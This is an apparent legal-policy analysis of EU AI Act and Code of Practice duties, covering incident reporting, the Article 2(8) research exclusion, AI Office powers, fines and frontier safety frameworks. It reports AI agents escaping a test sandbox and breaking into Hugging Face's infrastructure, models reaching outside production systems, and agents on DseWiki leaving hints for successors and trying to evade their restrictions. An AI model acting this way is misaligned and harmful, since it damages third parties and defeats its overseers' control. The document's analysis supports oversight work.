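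The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that normally block high-risk activity because it wanted to find the upper limit of the models' cyber abilities.

The agents compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Hardwareluxx reported that the agents did not affect other models, datasets or packages that customers use, but Euronews reported that the incident affected customers in the EU, which matters for the legal argument below. Both reports could be correct if the breach involved internal systems that those customers rely on.

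Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agent was its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). On 23 July, the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission. According to The Indian Express, officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before these became public. For OpenAI, this probably means before its announcement on 21 July, since Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack.

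The most plausible grounds for treating the attack as a serious incident under the Act are serious harm to property and infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, such as data-protection rules. Nobody died, and a platform for sharing models is not obviously critical infrastructure. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI had to report the attack. The question is easier under the Code, because its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches expressly includes cyberattacks.

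The five days run from when OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement. If it found out on 16 July, the initial report was due on 21 July, and a notification before the public announcement would have been on time. If its staff noticed the escape on 9 July, the report was due on 14 July. The Commission has not published the date of the notification. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's first message contained everything an initial report requires, since the officials said on 31 July that both companies would provide more information.

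All four duties applied to the attack. OpenAI had to report it and reassess the risks of cyber offence and loss of control. The escape also raised doubts about OpenAI's security, because the Code counts models among insider threats.

The duty to evaluate is more awkward, because OpenAI was doing much of what the Code asks for. To draw out a model's full hacking ability, a company has to run its most dangerous version and ask it to hack. The test environment therefore has to withstand a more skilled attacker than the product's ordinary users are likely to be. If a company improves its elicitation without improving its containment, an escape becomes more likely.

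### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs, apparently in response to the Hugging Face attack, and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to the production systems of outside organisations. The models were meant to work in secured test environments, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before disclosing them publicly on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

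If each incident occurred in a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. A spot check of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them:

1 − (1 − 3/140,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.02

Anthropic could find the incidents only because it had kept the records and searched all of them. Keeping and searching records falls under the tracking duty in Article 55(1)(c), which gets less attention than the reporting duty.

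It is less clear than in OpenAI's case that these were serious incidents. Unauthorised access to a production system is a cybersecurity breach, so the five-day deadline would apply if the breach was serious. That could depend on what the models read or changed, and on how long the organisations took to recover. Under the Act's own definition, access alone is probably not enough. Someone would have to show serious harm to property or, for example, a breach of data-protection duties.

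The deadline would have started during the review, when Anthropic learned what its models had done, even if the access had happened much earlier. Anthropic could therefore have reported on time despite missing the incidents when they happened. The more obvious weakness is in the duties on cybersecurity and evaluation, because the error was in the test set-up and nobody noticed it while the tests were running.

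Other developers have had the same problem. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

### OpenAI's agents on DseWiki

DseWiki is a German wiki for software developers. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used it to store results, exchange links and answers, and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions and to exploit security flaws in the site.

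Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, investigated the activity. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reports that they counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. The edits averaged about 277 a day over 53 days, but fewer than five per agent. Monitoring each agent separately might therefore have revealed little that was unusual.

Hennis checks the wiki case against the Act's four harms and finds that it fits none of them well. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account indicates a breach of obligations protecting fundamental rights. Filling a dormant wiki with agents' messages also falls well short of serious harm to property.

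That seems right on the known facts, so probably no deadline applied. OpenAI might have had five days to report the incident if an agent had broken into the site, and would have had 15 days if the edits had seriously harmed the owner's property. Hennis also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly, so either deadline might have passed by then.

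The wiki is more important for the duty to assess and mitigate risk. Agents that leave hints for their successors and try to evade their restrictions provide evidence about loss of control, whether or not they harm anyone. Hennis points out that the Code lists public forums among the places a company can monitor for patterns of use. Such monitoring might have found the noticeboard in May.

#### Did OpenAI report it?

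When asked about DseWiki on 7 September, Regnier said that the Commission was aware of the incident and had received an incident report from OpenAI, but he declined to say when the report had arrived. Hennis took this to mean that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki, perhaps without being required to.

But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. It links this claim to its coverage of the Commission's warning that reporting is not just a "tick-box", the same phrase Hennis quotes from Regnier, so both accounts may come from the same remarks. One possible explanation is that Regnier meant the Hugging Face report, which the Commission already had.

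Euractiv focused on another case, in which OpenAI's agents had also used RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* reports that the registry stopped accepting new users for four days in mid-May and took down over 500 malicious files. Independent researchers, who made the agents' involvement public in September, said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that its agents had used the registry only for harmless tasks and to gather public information.

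A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Soares describes this as a failure to submit a report that the Act required, which goes further than the evidence. The four-day suspension of registrations was disruptive but not irreversible, and Euractiv notes that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

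| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | What the company told the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 9 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | OpenAI notified it, probably before 21 July |
| Three organisations | Before Anthropic's review in July | 30 July | Anthropic informed it before 30 July |
| DseWiki | 11 May to 2 July | By early September | Disputed |
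| RubyGems | May | September | No formal report by 18 September |

If Euractiv is right about the wiki, OpenAI reported the one case where its agents clearly broke into another company and left out the two less clear cases. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may read "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The Act allows this reading, but the AI Office would then rely on outside researchers for many early warnings.

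### What Article 2(8) excludes

All of this assumes that the duties applied. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

OpenAI's evaluation is hard to classify as a real-world test under the Act, even though its agents reached the internet. The Act uses that term for temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. A company plans such a test, but these agents reached the internet by escaping from a sandbox.

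Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the exclusion settles the matter. He argued this in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes at length. The Act, he said, "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it escaped during development.

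The Act's definitions support him. A company places a model on the market by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and OpenAI was not supplying a model to Hugging Face when its agents broke in. The exclusion also serves a purpose the legislature wanted. The European Parliament's *EU AI Act* describes the law as allowing companies to develop and test general-purpose models before public release.

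Four members of the European Parliament agree with Scannell about what the law covers, but regret its limits. They include Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. In September, they warned that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". According to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, they said this leaves people and businesses in Europe exposed to dangerous experiments. They want to close the gap and criticise the EU for abandoning its planned AI liability rules.

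### The case for covering development

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the systemic-risk duties cover a model's "entire lifecycle", from its large pre-training run until the company retires it. (Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large collection of data.) Several parts of the Act support this view.

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, placing on the market or use. If the duties began only at release, the word "development" would seem to add little. Scannell's side can reply that a provider could meet the duty at release by addressing risks created during development, such as dangerous behaviour learned in training. On that reading, the word still has a meaning, but a company has no such duty for a model it has not released.

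The recitals are stronger evidence that the obligations cover unreleased models. Recital 110 states that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle, and Recital 114 calls for appropriate measures throughout it. Recital 115 requires a provider to report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, which closely matches the Hugging Face case. But recitals help courts interpret the articles of an EU law and cannot override them. A court could also read Recital 115 as referring only to further development of a model already on sale.

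The best argument for applying obligations before release may be the duty to notify under Article 52, which arises once a company knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, often months before release. The European Commission describes this as a duty to notify "when developing a model with systemic risk". Article 2(8) therefore cannot remove every duty before release. Opponents can reply that notification is a small administrative task, and that requiring it early does not mean all of Article 55 applies from the same date.

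The Commission's guidelines adopt the lifecycle view, but they are not binding, and the Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

#### The argument from effects

Commission officials also make a narrower argument, based on a model's effects outside the laboratory. One told Euronews anonymously that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Regnier made the same argument in October, in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* He said the Act could be enforced against any provider "starting from the testing phase" after a loss of control that affects the internal market.

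This is a sensible policy, since it leaves ordinary research alone and targets tests that hurt other people, but it is weaker as a reading of Article 2(8). The exclusion depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, and has no exception for tests that go wrong. The Commission would have a stronger argument that the exclusion protects testing "activity", and that breaking into another company is no longer part of the test. It would still have to find a duty that applies to the unreleased model, because losing the exclusion does not by itself place the model on the market.

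The effects argument also differs from the lifecycle view on when a company with poor containment is in breach. Under the lifecycle view, the duties apply from the start of pre-training, so the company is in breach before anything escapes, whereas under the effects argument it is not in breach until there are effects in the EU. The two are compatible if the lifecycle view describes what the law requires and the effects test describes when the Commission will choose to act, but the Commission's officials have not described them that way.

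Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market, and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models raises complex interpretive questions. He compared this with EU product liability law, which lets a manufacturer argue in its defense that it never meant the product to leave its control. He asked whether that argument should be enough for AI, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape. The second approach would fit Article 55 well, because the article's duties concern precautions.

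### Released models, unreleased models and internal use

The argument about Article 2(8) matters less for models already on the market. The exclusion covers only activity before release, so a company that tests a released model cannot rely on it.

GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face case. If it was on sale in the EU by 9 July, OpenAI had to meet all four duties for it, whatever the status of the other model. OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards for the test, but this probably does not make the tested copy a separate model, because the Code treats a copy with fewer safeguards as another version of the model on the market. OpenAI could still argue that the unreleased model caused most of the damage, and the AI Office would then need records showing which model took which actions.

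Anthropic likewise cannot rely on Article 2(8) for any Claude model that was on sale in the EU when the model entered an outside system. Whether it can do so for models it had not released is still disputed.

A company may also use an unreleased model internally for months to write software, check other models or do research. This is hard to describe as testing if the company depends on the results. The Commission already treats internal use as placing on the market if a service for others depends on it. Recital 97 exempts some other internal processes, but under the same recital, models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations".

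Suppose Tern's developer, the invented company from earlier sections, has finished a stronger model and not released it. The position depends on what the company does with it:

| What the company does | Is the model covered? |
|---|---|
| Tests Tern, which is on sale in the EU | Yes. Article 2(8) no longer applies to Tern |
| Tests the stronger model in a sandbox | Probably not on the wording of Article 2(8); yes on the Commission's lifecycle view |
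| Tests the stronger model, which escapes and attacks a European company | Disputed. The Commission says yes, Scannell no |
| Uses the stronger model to filter every request that EU customers send to Tern | Probably yes, because the service depends on it |
| Uses the stronger model only to help its own researchers | Disputed. Recital 97 supports coverage, but the company has supplied nothing to the market |

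The last row may become the most important. A company can gain a great deal from a model that speeds up its own research, and has less reason to release it if release brings obligations. On the narrow reading of the Act, the most capable models could then have the fewest legal duties. But the broad reading would require European risk assessments for research done entirely in California that may never lead to a product.

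The Code avoids some of this difficulty for signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because Measure 4.2 also covers development and internal use. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators check whether companies keep their commitments under the Code. He also thinks regulators should clarify which safeguards they could require after an incident, which might include cutting a model off from the internet until the company fixes the problem.

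This approach is practical, but the Code is only a way to demonstrate compliance with the Act and cannot extend it. If the Court of Justice held that Article 55 does not cover unreleased models, a signatory that broke a commitment about one would not necessarily have broken the law. Companies would still have to follow other EU law during research and testing, as Article 2(8) requires, and Pandit points to the EU's rules on cybersecurity and data protection.

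### The position in late 2026

The Commission has acted on its broader reading without waiting for a court to rule. On 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in Dublin that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had sent requests for information. Euronews reported that the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic, because the AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered about the Hugging Face attack and the three break-ins insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen had told the Act's scientific panel on 9 October that the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

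According to Euronews, the panel's experts warned that leading developers were building more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might be going unreported.

By mid-October, the Commission had not announced any finding that either company had broken the Act. It may never need to settle the dispute in these cases, because it can ask how OpenAI and Anthropic contain the models they already sell. Their answers will probably describe the same test environments they use for unreleased models. A company that objected would have to explain why its security was adequate for a released model when an unreleased one had escaped from the same environment. The case would be harder if a developer's only dangerous model had never been put on sale.

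## Reports to the AI Office, its powers and the penalties

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, so the AI Office should already have known a good deal about their newer models before it sent its requests. Each signatory gives the Office its Framework and, for each model with systemic risk, a Model Report covering test results, safeguards and the company's reasons for going ahead with the model. According to the European Commission, companies file both through EU SEND, a secure platform that also takes notifications of new models and reports of serious incidents.

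### What the Model Report contains

Under Commitment 7 of the European Commission's Code, the company's reasons for accepting the risks must come with a list of the foreseeable conditions under which they would fail. For Tern, the invented model from earlier sections, the list might include these:

- Thirty or more criminal groups a year try to use Tern, instead of the 20 the company assumed. The expected number of major attacks would then exceed the company's limit of one every twenty years.
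- More than 6.7% of attempts to get past the filters succeed.
- A new tool raises Tern's score, including the safety margin, to 60%, which is Tier 3.

The company has to update the report if one of the conditions it set is met. This gives it a reason to write vague conditions, such as "a material increase in misuse", because it is hard to prove they have been met. The AI Office should ask for numerical conditions wherever the company used numbers to justify the release.

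The other parts of the report cover the model, the evidence and the company's plans:

| Part | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Model | Architecture, abilities, training method and data; the versions on sale or in use; the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) |
| Use | How people use the model and are likely to use it, including to develop, oversee or test other models |
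| Risks and tests | Risk estimates with and without safeguards; all relevant test results, with the scoring and elicitation methods |
| Safeguards | Safety measures and their limits; the Security Goal and how the company meets it |
| External reports | Available reports from independent evaluators and outside security reviewers |
| Next six months | How the company intends to develop the model further, and how later models may differ |
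| Wider changes | Discoveries that could change the risks of AI more generally, such as a much more efficient architecture |

The information in the last two rows gives the AI Office some warning of a company's plans. It also includes some of the company's most valuable secrets, so the company may be tempted to describe its plans in very general terms. The Code asks only for a "high-level description" of them.

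For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A reader can use them to check whether the model really solved the task or whether a software fault made it fail. But five samples will usually miss a rare problem. If the model cheated in 5% of runs, the chance that the samples include at least one such run is:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23

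The AI Office would need 59 random samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 5% of runs. It can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of samples. The company must also supply any runs that materially help to explain a risk, even if they were not in the random selection.

External evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. A company can attach a report without endorsing it. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail throughout.

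### A release calendar

The dates depend on when the company notifies the Commission that its model will cross the compute threshold, and on when it releases the model. This is how they might fall for a company's first model with systemic risk:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The company learns that its model will cross the threshold |
| 15 March | Last day to notify the Commission; the company does so that day |
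| 12 April | Last day to confirm the Framework, four weeks after the notification |
| 19 April | Last day to give the AI Office the Framework, five business days after confirmation |
| 1 September | The company releases the model; Model Report due |
| 22 September | Full Model Report due if the company may use the 15-business-day delay |
| 1 March 2028 | Updated Model Report due |
| 1 September 2028 | Yearly assessment of the Framework due |
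| 1 September 2037 | End of the ten years for which the company must keep its technical documentation |

The company confirms a Framework by getting the approvals that its own rules require. It must do this by four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before release, whichever is earlier. If it had notified the Commission only on 11 August, three weeks before release, it would have had one week to confirm the Framework.

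A company must submit its Model Report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, but it does not have to wait for a reply. The AI Office therefore does not license models, and it might first read the report after millions of people have started using the model.

The 15-business-day delay is available only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. In the meantime, the company must send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any wider changes to the risks, but it need not include the test results or samples. The AI Office could therefore wait three weeks for the evidence it needs to check the company's reasons for thinking its model is safe.

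The six-monthly update applies to a company's most capable models on the market. A company can skip it if nothing about the model's abilities, behaviour or tools has changed since the last report, if a more capable model will come out in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk. Once the company has confirmed an update, it normally has five business days to give it to the AI Office.

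### What the company must publish and what it may withhold

A signatory must publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published. It need not publish a summary of a Model Report if the model is similarly safe or safer, or a summary of its Framework if all its models are similarly safe or safer.

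The company is the first to judge whether publication is necessary, and it could claim that sending the full report to the AI Office is enough. That argument would be weak if the model is widely used, because outside researchers often find faults that a company missed, and they need to know what it tested.

A company can withhold much less from the AI Office. It may redact its Model Report only where a national security law that binds the company requires it to. For instance, an American developer might have to redact classified results about nuclear weapons, and the AI Office would then have to judge the company's conclusion without them. EU law requires the AI Office to keep the rest of the report confidential.

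Under Commitment 10, the company must also keep more detailed documentation ready in case the AI Office asks for it. This covers the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safety measures and, as far as the company knows, how other software uses the model. The company doesn't have to gather its records of key decisions about risk in one place until the AI Office asks for them.

### Requests for information

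The AI Office prefers to settle questions through informal technical dialogue, but it can't compel a company to take part. Under Article 91 (European Commission, *Article 91*), the Commission can request the documents a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send a request. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

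Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests.

The title may also mislead companies about whether they have to reply. According to a legal article on Mondaq, companies need not answer a simple request about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but they risk a fine if they answer falsely. Article 91 gives model providers no such option, because the provider "shall supply the information requested".

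Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can send a second request to a company that ignores the first, and can fine the company if it ignores both. The Act's article on fines does not mention a second request, so this is probably the Commission's practice and not a legal condition. The practice is cautious because Article 91 requires the request to warn of fines for bad answers, but not of fines for not answering.

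### Testing the model

If the company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, even if the company has answered every question.

The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, specifies that access may extend to the model weights, the servers that run the model and everything the company's own employees can reach. The Commission can set a minimum speed, so that a company can't offer a connection too slow for thousands of test runs. It can also make the company turn off logging,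 so that the company can't learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider shared owners, managers or staff, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Few organisations can test frontier models, and several of those have recent agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, but the provider could object to their appointment. The Commission can avoid some of this problem by choosing members of the scientific panel, whom it may appoint directly.

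The Commission is also preparing to do more tests itself. In September 2026, it was building its own secure test environments and in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade report that cites the technology site Heise.

### Demands for changes or withdrawal

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to take appropriate measures to comply with the Act, including measures to mitigate a systemic risk that the AI Office has identified, according to the recital reproduced by SpringLex. The Commission can also ask the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

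In Tern's case, the Commission's mildest demand might be that the provider repair the filter that failed in the payroll attack. A stronger demand would be that the provider limit Tern to vetted users until the repair was finished. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding, and it can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks them.

Because these steps take time, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that appears justified on first examination. Its order can keep a model off the market.

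A company might challenge such an order in court. The regulation cites two provisions as its basis. They let the Commission set detailed rules for evaluations and for fine proceedings, and the company could argue that a power to block a product goes beyond such rules. The Commission could reply that the Act already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation only makes that power usable in an emergency.

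For a large developer, losing access to the EU market could cost more than a fine. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* reports that Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He bases this on the early enforcement of the EU's data protection and network security laws.

### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently done one of four things listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

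1. broken the Act's rules for such providers;
2. failed to answer a request for information, or given wrong, incomplete or misleading answers;
3. not carried out a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
4. not given the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum is 3% of the company's total worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, since 0.03 × 500 = 15. Above that, the percentage sets the ceiling:

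| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The ceiling is a much larger share of turnover for the company in the first row, at 15%. Most fines should be below the ceiling, because they depend on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement.

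A misleading answer to the Commission carries the same maximum fine as a failure to assess systemic risk. Hiding a bad test result therefore doesn't reduce the maximum fine, though a company may hide one in the hope that nobody will find out. Missing one of the Code's deadlines is not itself a listed ground for a fine. If a signatory sent its Model Report a month late, the Commission would still have to show that the signatory had infringed the Act, and could use the delay as part of its evidence.

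Before it fines a company, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file, but they may not share it with the company, to protect competitors whose information may also be in it.

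The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Investigative steps, including requests for information, restart this period, but the total can't exceed ten years. For example, if an infringement ends on 1 October 2026 and the Commission sends a request about it on 1 March 2027, it has until 1 March 2032. Further steps could extend that deadline, but not beyond 1 October 2036. Time when a case is before the Court of Justice doesn't count.

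### Experts, informants and staff

A company's own documents may not show that it has broken the rules, so the AI Office needs other sources. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, advises the AI Office on model testing as its Lead Scientific Adviser.

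The AI Office has also opened three channels for reporting violations, but two of them are of most use against model providers:

- Employees, contractors and others who work with a provider can use the Whistleblower Tool. They can stay anonymous, write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.
- Companies that build products on a model can complain about its provider. They must sign the form and give reasons, so they cannot stay anonymous.

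The general Complaint Tool covers AI systems but not the duties in Articles 53 to 55. So independent researchers who find that a company's agents have taken over a website have no formal channel of their own for reporting it, although they can write to the AI Office or publish what they found.

Whistleblowers may be the best source of information on whether companies comply with the duties that are hardest to check from outside. An engineer would know if a company had cut its tests short to meet a launch date or left a copy of the model weights on a badly protected server. The engineer might still hesitate to report it, because only a few people may know about it and the company could guess who reported it.

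The AI Office needs staff to read the reports, follow up the tips and test the models. Before its enforcement powers began, it had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The figures of 40 and 160 may not count exactly the same jobs, but the gap is large. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides some support.

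### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler gives the date as 24 August 2026, and the article on Mondaq gives 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the same day that companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received the requests. Both accounts fit Monday 24 August and rule out 29 August as the date of the first requests.

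Reports also differ on who received which questions. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes more than 30 companies answering questions about safety and security. Euractiv's account, based on its interview with Virkkunen, separates two groups:

| Subject | Recipients | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Some developers of the "most advanced" models; number not published | Protection of models and physical infrastructure; access for external evaluators; use of outside safety recommendations; monitoring after release |
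| Copyright and training data | More than 30 companies | Compliance with EU copyright rules; the public summary of training data |

Euractiv's version is more reliable because it comes from the commissioner herself. It also fits Mätzler's account, in which providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The figure of 30 therefore mostly counts companies the Commission suspected of neglecting copyright and transparency. These companies had not published the training summary or had not answered informal questions.

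The safety questions were well chosen. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, which covers both ordinary thieves and models that escape from tests. The questions about evaluators and monitoring concern two areas where the Code gives companies a lot of discretion and the public learns little.

As of 11 October, the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48. Virkkunen said it was also advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. In her Dublin speech three days later, she said the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act, according to Bot Mutiny.

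Mätzler's article of 2 December still focuses on the August requests. By then, no fine, formal finding of a breach or order under Article 93 appears to have followed. Three months is a short time for such a case, so the lack of a decision is weak evidence that the companies complied.

### Who has signed the Code, and what happens to the others

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. Besides the large developers already named, they include IBM and many smaller companies, such as Aleph Alpha and Bria AI. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the main Chinese developers, are not on the list. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to signatories that have a model with systemic risk.

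xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter, said in July 2025 that it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. It has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

Meta refused to sign the Code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code does go beyond the Act in its detail. Article 55, for example, does not mention independent external evaluators or a five-day deadline. But Meta still has to decide what "adequate" security and "undue" delay mean for its own models, and without the Code it can be less sure that the AI Office will agree.

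If a company that has not signed the Code promises to report cyberattacks within ten days as part of its alternative means of compliance, the AI Office would have to argue that ten days is an undue delay. It could not object simply because the Code allows five, but it would probably use the Code as evidence of what is feasible. The company could best prepare by making a table that compares each measure in the Code with its own and explains every difference.

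Non-signatories may also get more formal requests. EUbusiness reported in 2025 that the AI Office would work closely with providers in the first year, particularly those that followed the Code. In August 2026, Virkkunen said that the safety requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The AI Office has more to ask a company that stays out of that dialogue. But signatories can get formal requests too, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

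## How the duties compare with voluntary frontier safety frameworks

Most of the large developers had written rules for dangerous models before the AI Act required any. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. By March 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR (2025). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe these documents as a foundation for later regulation, including the Code.

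In a typical framework, the company sets a threshold by describing a dangerous ability, such as helping people with ordinary scientific training to make a biological weapon, and tests new models for that ability. If a model has it, the company must add certain safeguards before release. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, for example, the company could deploy a model whose abilities were far enough below the threshold. It could also deploy a model above the threshold once it had added the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards and tested the model again to check that they were enough.

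### The current texts

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a voluntary framework and a separate one for legal compliance. The table compares the Code with Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires.

| | The Code | Anthropic's voluntary policy (July 2026) | OpenAI's legal framework (May 2026) |
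|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation, and any others the company identifies | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | The Code's four |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers, at least one of them unreached | Four capability thresholds, without fixed tests | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation |
| Evaluation | Full assessment before release, lighter tests at trigger points | Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analysis for much more capable models | Scalable tests before release, backed by other evidence such as expert red-teaming |
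| Outside testing | Required for each risk, with limited exceptions | Outside review of Risk Reports, required only in some cases | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Security | Must withstand insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | At least the existing ASL-3 protections | Encryption, access limits, audits and measures against insiders, with no stated class of outside attacker |
| Incident reporting | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days | Left to separate legal documents | Within the legal deadlines |
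| Rule for stopping | The company may not proceed while the risk is unacceptable | Anthropic promises delays only in certain competitive situations | OpenAI does not deploy a model while the risk is unacceptable |
| Who may change the text | The company, which must explain each change to its Framework and give the AI Office the new version | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's legal department oversees changes; two boards see the important ones |

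(The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.)

OpenAI's public summary of its Framework follows the Code closely but gives no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and prefers to watch for influence campaigns after release because it thinks tests before release are less useful. Even if that is right, the Code requires tiers for manipulation too. The full Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may include one.

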